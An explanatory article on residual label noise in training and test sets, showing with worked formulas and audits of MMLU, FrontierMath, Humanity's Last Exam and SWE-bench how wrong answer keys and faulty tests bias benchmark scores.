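# Residual Label Noise in Fine-Tuning and Test Sets, and the Bias It Puts into Benchmark Results

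## What is residual label noise, and how does it reach a benchmark result?

Residual label noise is the set of wrong labels that remain in a dataset after people or programs have checked and cleaned it. Suppose a company has 10,000 photographs labeled with animal names, and 800 of the labels (8%) are wrong. If a reviewer finds and corrects 80% of these errors, 160 remain, so 1.6% of the labels are still wrong. Errors this rare are easy to overlook, because someone who rechecks 40 photographs at random will find no mistake about half the time.

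Real checks can catch fewer than 80% of wrong labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image datasets, AI judges miss about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator finds. At that rate the company would keep about 267 errors, or 2.7%. Human checking leaves errors too. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), a relabelling of two datasets that pair sentences with logical formulas, says some mistakes may remain in the corrected versions. Some corrections are also wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had five people review each suspicious label, and even a unanimous correction was not always right.

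### Labels, splits and scores

A machine-learning model is a program whose output depends on many numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights in response to examples, which is how the model learns to recognise patterns and perform tasks (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026, glossary). Fine-tuning is a later, usually much smaller round of training that adapts an existing model to a specific purpose, such as answering medical questions or refusing dangerous requests.

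Developers divide their examples into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they use to measure how well the model performs on examples it was not trained on. A benchmark is a test set with scoring rules that many groups use to compare models. The most common score is accuracy, the share of test examples that the model gets right, so a model that gets 8,700 out of 10,000 right has an accuracy of 87%.

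A model's answer is "right" when it agrees with the label, which is the answer the dataset records for that example. The labels of a test set form its answer key. A label may be the name of a class ("husky"), a reference answer to a mathematics problem, a mark showing which of two replies a person preferred, or a set of software tests that a program must pass. Some labels are also used in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training procedure checks each of the model's answers against an objective criterion and rewards the model when the answer passes.

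A model's recorded score is its accuracy against the labels as they stand, and its true score is the accuracy it would have if every label were right. Northcutt and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "original accuracy" and "corrected accuracy", and point out that practitioners normally see only the original accuracy.

### What counts as a wrong label

A benchmark can mark a correct answer wrong for several reasons. Stanford AI Lab sorts flawed benchmark questions into three categories. The simplest is an incorrect answer key, such as one that gives 14 for a sum that comes to 12. An ambiguous question has more than one valid reading, but the key accepts the answer to only one. A grading issue is a fault in the scoring program, which might accept "4" and reject "$4.00".

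In software benchmarks, the answer key is harder to distinguish from the grader because the tests serve as both. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two examples from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem statement never mentions, so a working fix that names the function differently fails. In the other, the tests cover three separate bugs, but the statement describes only one. Three experts had independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set.

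From here on, noise means a label that is itself wrong, including a set of tests that rejects working programs. If a scoring program mishandles a dollar sign, that is a separate fault because the label is correct, although the model still loses marks and some audits include such faults in their totals. An ambiguous question counts as noise only if the recorded answer is not one of the defensible ones. Many auditors count ambiguous questions as errors regardless, because a model that picks a different defensible answer still loses the mark.

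The choice changes the totals a good deal. Northcutt and colleagues counted 2,916 label errors in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but their reviewers agreed on a single better label for only 1,428 of them. For the rest, the reviewers saw both candidate objects, saw neither, or could not agree.

Researchers disagree about what a label should record. People often label the same sentence differently even when all of them are careful. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) treats these differences as useful information about the example and calls for theory on what separates an error from a hard case. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tries to separate them in a task where people judge how one sentence bears on another. Annotators explain each label they give, and judgments of whether the label and explanation fit together are then used to distinguish errors from plausible variation.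 The paper still reports that little is known about what separates the two.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) shows that the link between ambiguity and label error depends on how the correct label is defined. Ambiguous items were roughly nine times as likely to carry a wrong label when judged against a shared consensus, but ambiguity lowered the odds of an error by about a third when labels were judged against each labeller's own view of the right answer. Rechecking the labels can't resolve this difference, because it comes from the definition of an error.

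The dataset's purpose also matters. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), pairs of near-equivalent answers may be usable for training, where noise averages over many examples, but they make poor test items because a benchmark ranks models as if every label were correct.

### Random, class-dependent and example-dependent noise

Two datasets with the same noise rate can contain very different errors. The standard taxonomy sorts errors by what their probability depends on. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) credits Frénay and Verleysen with the detailed analysis of this taxonomy.

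Random noise ignores the example altogether. With K classes and a noise rate η, a label stays correct with probability 1 − η, and each of the wrong classes is equally likely to replace it:

P(recorded class j | true class i) = 1 − η if j = i, and η / (K − 1) if j ≠ i.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) defines symmetric noise this way. Accidental key presses produce noise close to this. With ten animal classes and η = 1.6%, a photograph of a wolf has about a 0.18% chance of being given each of the nine wrong labels.

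In class-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, give the example of annotators who label wolves as huskies at a fairly constant rate, whatever the background or angle of the picture. A table of probabilities, with one row for each true class and one column for each recorded class, describes such noise completely. All 160 errors in the company's photographs could be wolves labeled as huskies. If the set contains 500 wolves, 32% of them would then be mislabeled and every photograph of another class would be labeled correctly, but the overall noise rate would still be 1.6%.

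With example-dependent noise, the chance of an error also varies between examples of the same class. Zhu and colleagues note that a blurry X-ray is more likely to be misdiagnosed than a sharp one. Islam and colleagues create this noise by degrading images and having a panel of classifiers label them. For example, specks gradually fill the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it resembles an 8, and an image of a dog loses contrast until little more than a silhouette remains, which could also be a black cat's.

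Errors that follow a pattern, such as wolves mislabeled as huskies, are systematic noise. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the example of a language model that consistently assigns higher scores than human annotators do. The guide warns that annotation error can distort later analysis even when accuracy and agreement between annotators are high. Northcutt and colleagues found that the errors in their ten datasets were mostly systematic. For example, a tiger is far more likely to be mislabeled as a cheetah than as a CD player.

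A faulty construction rule or a copied mistake can produce the same error in many items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* reports that, among suspicious items inspected by hand, the most common source of error was how builders had constructed and verified the benchmark. For example, such a rule might mark a reply correct because it met a surface requirement, even though the rejected reply served the request better. Other errors came unchanged from older datasets and sometimes spread across many generated variants of one question.

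Cleaning probably makes the remaining errors even less random, because a check removes the errors it detects best. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. One group of suspicious labels looked normal individually and conflicted only with the labels of similar conversations. Filters that score each record alone missed over 99% of that group. The 160 errors that survive the company's check are therefore unlikely to be a random fifth of the original 800.

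### The two routes

Wrong labels in the training split change the model, because training fits the weights to the labels, including the wrong ones. A model trained on wolves labeled "husky" may end up worse at telling the two apart, and its true score may fall.

Wrong labels in the test split change the model's measured score but not the model itself. If a photograph of a wolf is labeled "husky", a model that correctly answers "wolf" gets no credit. If 160 of the labels in a 10,000-photograph test set are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 98.4%, which is the test set's score ceiling.

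The preference audit by Song and colleagues shows the routes separately. They audited Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs, each labeled with the reply that a person preferred. The researchers flagged suspicious pairs in both splits and asked an AI judge to confirm the errors. The judge confirmed 191 errors in the test split, and the researchers reversed the labels on 142 of those pairs and dropped the rest. They then trained one version of the same model from scratch on the original training labels and another on the repaired ones, and scored both versions against the original and the repaired test labels.

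| Training labels | Score on original test labels | Score on repaired test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.45% | 69.18% |
| Repaired | 68.96% | 69.77% |

The model is the same across the top row, so the 0.73 points come entirely from the answer key. The 0.51 points down the first column come from changing the model while keeping the key fixed. The exact sizes are tentative because each training set had only one run from scratch, and the AI judge's verdicts on the training data were not checked against new human labels. Judges from three companies all agreed on only 48% of the flagged test pairs, mainly because they differed in how strict they were about calling a label wrong. Still, something was clearly wrong with the confirmed test errors, since three models disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of them, compared with about 37% of all test pairs.

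### Bias and sampling error

A test set is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, so the score depends partly on which questions happened to be chosen. This sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a test four times as long has half the error. Wrong test labels cause bias, which shifts the score in a fixed direction. The size of that shift stays the same as the test grows, provided the new questions have the same kind of label errors at the same rate.

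*UniCode* (2025), a paper on testing models' reasoning about code, considers a model with a true score of 80%. If 6% of the tasks are faulty and the model passes half of those, its expected recorded score is 78.2%, 1.8 points too low. The same figures give the following margins for a 95% confidence interval, the range researchers usually report around a score to allow for sampling error.

| Questions in the test | Margin from sampling error | Bias from faulty tasks |
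|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 8.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | ± 2.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 10,000 | ± 0.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 100,000 | ± 0.3 points | 1.8 points |

With 100 questions, the bias is small compared with the sampling error. Above roughly 2,000 questions, the bias is larger. With 10,000, the typical confidence interval runs from 77.4% to 79.0% and excludes the true score of 80%, because a larger test narrows the interval without removing the bias. *UniCode* argues that a benchmark with a few faulty tasks is still trustworthy if its users model the faults and then correct or bound the bias. That requires knowing, at least roughly, how many tasks are faulty.

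Bias from other causes behaves the same way. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows this with users' satisfaction ratings of chatbot replies, using a sample that over-represents the replies users rejected. The bias persists as the sample grows, and the 95% intervals contain the true value much less than 95% of the time.

Random noise biases a score too. "Random" describes where the errors fall, and their effects on an accurate model's score do not cancel out. Each wrong label causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, and the model regains a mark only when its own mistake matches a wrong label.

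### Contamination and leakage

Contamination here means that a small share of the examples in a dataset are wrongly labelled. *UniCode* uses the word similarly, for its faulty tasks. Much of the literature on language models instead uses it for the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which is more clearly called leakage. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of test examples, reworded examples with the same meaning, and training examples from the same distribution as the test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare leakage to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having seen the answer key.

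Wrong test labels usually lower a strong model's score, but leakage usually raises scores, so it can hide the effect of wrong labels when a benchmark has both. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had information about the parameter from the software's later release notes. In the extreme case, a model that had memorised an entire answer key, mistakes included, would score 100% on a test where a model that answered every question correctly would score at most 98.4%.

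## How many wrong labels remain after careful curation?

Estimates of the share of questions with errors range from about 6% to more than 40% across well-known benchmarks. The higher estimates are for newer and harder benchmarks, even though experts reviewed them before release. The errors include unclear questions, faulty graders and lax software tests as well as wrong labels.

### Exam questions

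MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, with questions that students helped collect from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had 14 experts recheck 100 randomly chosen questions per subject, 5,700 in all, and trace them to their original sources where possible. The experts counted a question as faulty if the question or its options were unclear, if no option or more than one option was right, or if the answer key was wrong. They found faults in more than 9% of the sample. Because the sample gave every subject equal weight regardless of its size, the researchers adjusted for subject size and estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

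The faults are concentrated in certain subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, and about a third had a wrong answer in the key. In one, the answer marked correct for how best to prevent future Ebola outbreaks is to send EU and US army teams to West Africa. In a formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, although they mean the same thing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all the virology questions and first on the sound ones. However, only 43 virology questions were sound, so a model scoring 90% on them has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way, and ranking first is weak evidence that a model is better than the others.

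More than 60 mathematicians helped write FrontierMath's several hundred unpublished problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that experts had reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, later put the original estimate at 7% in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). That figure counts fatal ambiguities as well as faults in the answer key or the grading script. At the time, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe.

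The true figure was several times higher. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a thorough human review. Epoch AI released the corrected version a month later. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). The faulty problems included 128 of the 300 in the main set, Tiers 1–3, and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest set.

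The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier correction to a Tier 4 problem with a faulty grader. When Epoch regraded the old answers, it found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. One of the public sample problems had a mistake in its statement, and several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose "across the board" after the June corrections and that the ranking of models stayed similar. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, a score of 13% in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI lists it at 20% on the corrected version, or about eight of the 41 remaining private problems. Part of that gain may have other causes, because Epoch AI also gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text they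 read and write) from November 2025 and reran some models.

On the main set, the old Tiers 1–3, a model that solved every sound problem but matched the recorded answer on none of the faulty ones would have scored about 57%. GPT-5.4 Pro came close with 50%, a record at the time (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*), as did its successor GPT-5.5 Pro with 52.4% (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-5.5*). Claude Fable 5 then scored 87% on the corrected set. It is a newer model, so the increase reflects both better mathematics and a better answer key, but it could have scored 87% on the old set only by matching the recorded answers to many faulty problems.

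The errors probably also account for much of the apparent difficulty in Epoch's 2025 analysis. By October of that year, models had together solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. Of the whole benchmark, Epoch guessed that about 20% was sound but out of reach for the models of the time. The 125 unsolved problems are close in number to the 128 that Epoch later corrected or removed. The two groups can't match exactly, since a model sometimes passes a faulty problem by guessing what its writer meant.

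Some evidence suggests that few errors remain in Tier 4. Epoch AI's best listed score for the corrected version is 100%, so at least one model matched every recorded answer. Most of the answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, which a model is very unlikely to match by chance. The score is weaker evidence if the model had seen the answers, or if the reviewers had relied on similar models to correct them.

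### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions from mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, reported that peer-reviewed work directly contradicts the answers to 29% (± 3.7 points) of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of terrestrial matter. The listed answer is oganesson, but scientists have made only five atoms of it, and published tallies of terrestrial matter leave it out.

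FutureHouse blamed the way the benchmark's makers chose questions. Writers had to submit questions that leading models got wrong, and reviewers did not have to verify a question's explanation in full if that would take more than five minutes. The first rule favours wrong keys, because a model that answers correctly "fails" a question whose key is wrong. Suppose a share ε₀ of the submitted questions have a wrong key, and that models fail a share f of the sound ones and all of the rest. Among the questions that survive the filter, the share with a wrong key is

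ε₀ / (ε₀ + (1 − ε₀) f).

If 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer key and models fail 10% of the sound questions, a filter that keeps only the questions models fail will keep 50 with wrong keys and 95 sound ones. This raises the noise rate from 5% to 34% before any reviewer sees a question. Better models raise it further because they fail fewer of the sound questions. Any benchmark built from questions that models fail has this problem, so its reviewers need to be much more careful than reviewers of an ordinary exam.

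A team at Alibaba later rechecked the whole set in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists separately judged each question's statement, answer and rationale (the worked explanation of the answer), several AI models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They kept 668 questions unchanged and revised another 1,143 that looked faulty but fixable, choosing or combining repairs proposed by two independent groups of experts. The team labelled the remaining 689 "uncertain" because it could not establish whether they were valid.

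It would be a mistake to read this as 1,143 wrong labels. The team's 19 categories of error include ten that concern only the rationale, such as redundant steps, and benchmark scores ignore the rationale altogether. The published scores give a way to estimate how many revisions matter. Zhai and colleagues tested models on all the text-only questions and also on just those whose statement or answer they had revised. If nothing else changed between the two versions, then

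share of questions with a revised statement or answer = gain on all questions / gain on those questions.

For GPT-5.2 the gains are 9.95 and 38.04 points, and dividing the first by the second gives 26%. The ratio is between 24% and 29% for the seven models in the results table, and 26% for five of them. The team revised 46% of the full set, so about four in ten revisions probably changed only the rationale, if questions with images resemble the others. The 26% includes some statements that needed only a notation fix, but nobody knows how many of the 689 uncertain questions are faulty. If all of them were, the total would be a little over half the benchmark.

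The scores themselves rose a lot.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, verified version | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, verified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

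Zhai and colleagues summarize the gain as 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the repaired questions, though DeepSeek's overall gain is slightly larger. The order of the models stayed the same apart from one broken tie. Models also looked less overconfident, because many of the confident answers marked wrong under the original key were correct. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and how often it is right, fell from 63 to 28 on the repaired questions.

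These gains may be somewhat too large. The team used the models' attempts to help find suspicious questions, which tends to select questions where models were losing marks, and models also proposed some of the repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but a key that leans towards the answers models commonly give would raise every model's score. Consistent with this concern, Grok 4.1 is about 19 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the full verified set but only about 6 points behind on the repaired questions. The gap could also be smaller because the repaired questions are easier, and the published scores aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

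### Software tests

In two audits of programming benchmarks, OpenAI checked whether the tests separate working programs from broken ones. The earlier audit examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, those that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a second team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a particular implementation, and in another 18.8% they check for features that the task description doesn't mention.

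Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because the engineers did not review the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months, so the remaining failures were weak evidence of programming ability.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the set. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for two further reviews. In the first, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times inside its code repository, and a researcher made the final judgment.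 In the second, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before they saw the agents' analysis. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks) and the second found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A pass rate above 70% is compatible with 30% of the tasks being broken, because a broken task is often possible to pass. "Broken" means that passing or failing the tests is poor evidence of whether the program does what the instructions asked.

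A pass rate of 80.3% means the model passed 587 tasks. There are fewer sound tasks than that, so it must have passed some broken ones.

| | Researcher and agents | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest broken tasks passed at 80.3% | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks with lax tests as a leading fault | about 30 | about 69 |

Lax tests explain some but not all of these passes. They barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete program can pass and raise the model's score. But even if the best model passed every task in the bottom row, it must also have passed at least 26 broken tasks with other leading faults by the first count, and at least 36 by the second.

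Some of those passes are probably good guesses. If the tests require a function name that the instructions leave out, a model may guess it from the project's naming conventions in nearby code. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the repositories so that they could tell ordinary vagueness, which a careful programmer can resolve, from requirements that nobody could infer.

The other explanation is memorization, for which the evidence is much stronger on SWE-bench Verified than on SWE-Bench Pro. After GPT-5.2 showed signs of having seen some Verified solutions, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, with up to 15 turns each, to test for memorized content. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the line numbers. The same test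 on SWE-Bench Pro found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Leakage may therefore account for some of the 80.3%, but OpenAI's results don't suggest that it accounts for most of it.

Flaws in SWE-Bench Pro can push a score up or down. Overly strict tests and missing requirements cause working programs to fail, while lax tests let faulty programs pass and leaked solutions let models pass tasks they didn't solve themselves. We therefore can't tell whether a score of 80.3% is too high or too low just from knowing that 30% of the tasks are broken.

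### Why estimates for one dataset differ

The definition of an error can change the total more than anything else. The same audit of Humanity's Last Exam could accurately be reported as finding that 26% of questions needed a new statement or answer, that 46% needed some revision, or that 73% did not pass unchanged. The rule for settling disagreements between experts also matters. After the FutureHouse review, the exam's makers checked a biology, chemistry and health subset themselves and reported that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. When a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, the figure was 25%, closer to FutureHouse's 29%.

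Definitions explain much less of the gap for FrontierMath. Epoch looked for errors serious enough to need correction in both 2024 and 2026, and the first estimate came from a random subsample, so the choice of problems shouldn't have biased it. Epoch added problems after the 2024 estimate, and these may have had a higher error rate, but that can hardly account for a rise from 5% to 42%. More likely, the second reviewers in 2024 missed most of the errors. A reviewer more or less has to solve a problem to find a mistake deep inside it, which can take days. By 2026, reviewers had help from models that could solve such problems. OpenAI similarly says that today's models can inspect software tests, programs and edge cases at a depth that used to be too expensive.

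An error rate from a human recheck is therefore best read as the rate of errors that those reviewers could find in the time they had. The low early estimates for FrontierMath were honest, but they reflected the reviewers' ability to find errors as well as the number of errors present. A second review that finds few errors is reassuring only if its reviewers would have found more had they existed.

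The number of uncertain cases also depends on the reviewers' expertise. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not accept in their first stage, they judged more than 92% of the statements in mathematics and in biology and medicine to be valid, compared with 30% in physics and between 22% and 27% in engineering and the humanities. Most of the rest in those fields were uncertain, and few were definitely wrong. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought experts could settle the answer reliably. A team with more engineers and historians would probably have been able to classify many of the uncertain questions as valid or wrong.

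The choice of which items to check can raise or lower an estimate. Checking only the items that models fail gives a high error rate within the audited group, because strong models fail few sound tasks and so faulty tasks make up much of what they fail. The writers' filter filled Humanity's Last Exam with wrong keys for the same reason. The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified is the rate among tasks that o3 failed, and quoting it as the error rate of the whole benchmark would overstate the known faults more than threefold.

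Such an audit also tends to miss faults that help a model. The two main faults that the engineers found in SWE-bench Verified both cause working programs to fail. Tasks with lax tests would usually have been among the 362 that o3 solved reliably, which nobody reviewed. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the filter covered every task, lax tests were a leading fault in 4% to 9% of tasks. The preference audit by Song and colleagues has a similar gap, because its AI judge checked only pairs that the researchers had already flagged.

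## How far can wrong test labels move a measured score?

Wrong test labels can move a score by at most the noise rate. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the measured score is within 5 points of the true score for any model. Strong models usually lose nearly all of those 5 points, because they answer most of the mislabeled questions correctly and get no credit. A model can also gain points if its wrong answers match the wrong labels.

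### When label errors are independent of the model's errors

Suppose a model with a true score of 97% takes a test of 10,000 four-option questions, 5% of which are mislabeled. Suppose also that the model is as likely to be right on a mislabeled question as on any other, and that the wrong labels are spread evenly over the three wrong options. The questions then form four groups.

| | Label is right | Label is wrong |
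|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 9,215 questions, 9,215 marks | 485 questions, no marks |
| Model is wrong | 285 questions, no marks | 15 questions, about 5 marks |

When the model and the label are both wrong, the model gets a mark only if it chose the same wrong option as the label, which happens a third of the time. The total is 9,220 marks, so the recorded score is 92.2%.

In general, let a be the true score, ε the noise rate, and q the chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong label. Then

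recorded score = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)εq.

The first term is the share of questions that are correctly labeled and correctly answered, and the second is the share where the model's wrong answer matches a wrong label. With two classes, q = 1, because there is only one wrong answer. With K classes and evenly spread errors, q = 1/(K − 1). If the answer is a large number or a formula, q is usually close to zero. For a strong model, q hardly affects the recorded score, which in the example is 92.15% with q = 0 and 92.3% with q = 1.

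*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) credits the two-class relationship to Lam and Stork's *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (2003), and a version for more classes to a 2009 paper by Carlotto. Su also notes that researchers have written much less about testing with noisy labels than about training with them.

### The ceiling, the gaps and the error rates

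A perfect model has a = 1, so its recorded score is 1 − ε, or 95% in the example. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that no classifier can beat this ceiling on average if label errors depend only on the true class and the right label is still the most common one within each class. A classifier can't tell from a picture of a wolf whether someone mislabeled it, so its best answer is always "wolf". A model can still exceed the ceiling on a particular test by luck or by memorizing the labels.

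Collecting the terms that contain a gives

recorded score = εq + a[1 − ε(1 + q)].

The term εq is the same for every model, so the recorded gap between two models is the true gap times the factor 1 − ε(1 + q), which is 0.933 here. A second model with a true score of 94% has a recorded score of 89.4%, so the true gap of 3 points is recorded as 2.8. With evenly spread errors, the recorded and true scores are equal only at a = 1/K, the score of random guessing. Above that score, label errors lower the recorded score, and the loss grows with the true score.

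Error rates change much more than gaps do. If e = 1 − a is the true error rate, then

recorded error rate = ε + e[1 − ε(1 + q)].

The better model's measured error rate is 7.8%, which is 2.6 times its true rate of 3%. The other model's is 10.6%, or 1.8 times its true rate of 6%. The better model makes half as many mistakes as the other, but by the recorded scores it appears to make only about a quarter fewer.

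Wrong labels are a severe problem in testing spam filters. Cormack and Kołcz (2009) report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that a good filter gets fewer than 0.5% of messages wrong on carefully labeled email, while people asked to sort email get 3% to 7% wrong. If 6% of the labels are wrong, the formula gives measured error rates of 6.4% and 6.9% for filters with true error rates of 0.5% and 1.0%, so the measured rates mostly reflect labeling errors.

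Noisy labels also make each question less informative. Lam and Stork calculated how many noisily labeled examples are worth one perfectly labeled example for estimating a classifier's error rate, and found that the number can be surprisingly low. If the noise rate is known, the formula above gives

r(1 − r) / (a(1 − a)s²),

where r is the recorded score and s is the factor by which gaps shrink. That is about 1.2 questions for a model with a true score of 75%, but 2.8 for the model at 97%.

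### The formula on real questions

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, offers a rough check. It started with 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists reviewed the 98 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt and judged 86 of them faulty, because the reference answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous or incomplete. The researchers removed those 86 and tested several models on the other 116.

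If models score zero on the faulty questions, then ε = 43% and q = 0, and every model's recorded score should be 57% of its score on the remaining questions.

| Model | All 202 questions | Remaining 116 | Points lost | First score as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.3% | 78.7% | 31.4 | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 75.7% | 28.6 | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 47.0% | 72.8% | 25.8 | 65% |
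| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.0% | 64.9% | 23.9 | 63% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 31.8% | 51.1% | 19.3 | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.3% | 38.8% | 14.5 | 63% |

The shares are a little above 57%, probably because the models scored a few points on the faulty questions. The best model lost more than twice as many points as the weakest, and the gap between them shrank from 39.9 points to 23.0, which is 58% of its original size.

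This checks the formula's shape more than its exact values, because nobody knows how the models would do on repaired versions of the 86 questions. Removing questions because GPT-5.6-Sol failed them also inflates its second score. But the other five models were not used to select the questions, and their shares are nearly the same.

### The bound without independence

Label errors and model errors are often related. For example, a blurry photograph can mislead both a labeler and a model. The limit on how far wrong labels can move a measured score doesn't depend on how the two kinds of error are related.

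To prove it, give each question two marks. The true mark is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 otherwise. The recorded mark is 1 if the answer agrees with the label and 0 otherwise. On a correctly labeled question the two marks are equal, and on a mislabeled one they differ by at most 1. Averaged over the whole test, they therefore differ by at most the share of mislabeled questions:

|recorded score − true score| ≤ ε.

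The exact difference depends only on what the model does on the mislabeled questions. Let u be the share of them that it answers correctly, and m the share on which it gives the same wrong answer as the label. It loses a mark it deserved on each question of the first kind and gains one it didn't deserve on each of the second. On the rest, it is wrong in some other way and gets no mark under either key. So

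recorded score − true score = ε(m − u).

A model reaches the lower end of the bound by answering every mislabeled question correctly, and the upper end by reproducing every wrong label. In the running example, the model with a true score of 94% could have a recorded score from 89% to 99%, and the 97% model could score from 92% to 98%. The 97% model has a lower maximum because it makes only 300 mistakes, so it can match at most 300 of the 500 wrong labels and is marked wrong for its correct answers to the other 200. A perfect model matches none of the wrong labels, so it must score 95%.

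Cormack and Kołcz describe the same effect for spam filters. With 6% of labels wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% might have a measured rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%. For a filter with a true rate of 1.0%, the range is 5.0% to 7.0%, so the worse filter can appear better.

Under independence, u equals a, which is high for strong models, so their scores fall near the bottom of their range. The recorded scores of 92.2% and 89.4% are therefore close to the minimums of 92% and 89%.

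### How a score ends up too high

Wrong labels raise a model's measured score when its mistakes follow the same pattern as the label errors. In the earlier example of the company with 10,000 animal photographs, 160 of the 500 wolves are labeled "husky" and every other label is right. A model that calls every wolf a husky and makes no other mistakes has a true score of 95%. It matches all 160 wrong labels, so its recorded score is 96.6%, which is too high by the full noise rate of 1.6 points. A perfect model has a recorded score of 98.4%, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 5 points to 1.8.

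In this example, the labelers' mistakes depend only on the species, not on the individual picture. The simple formula still fails because the model's errors and the label errors are concentrated in the same class.

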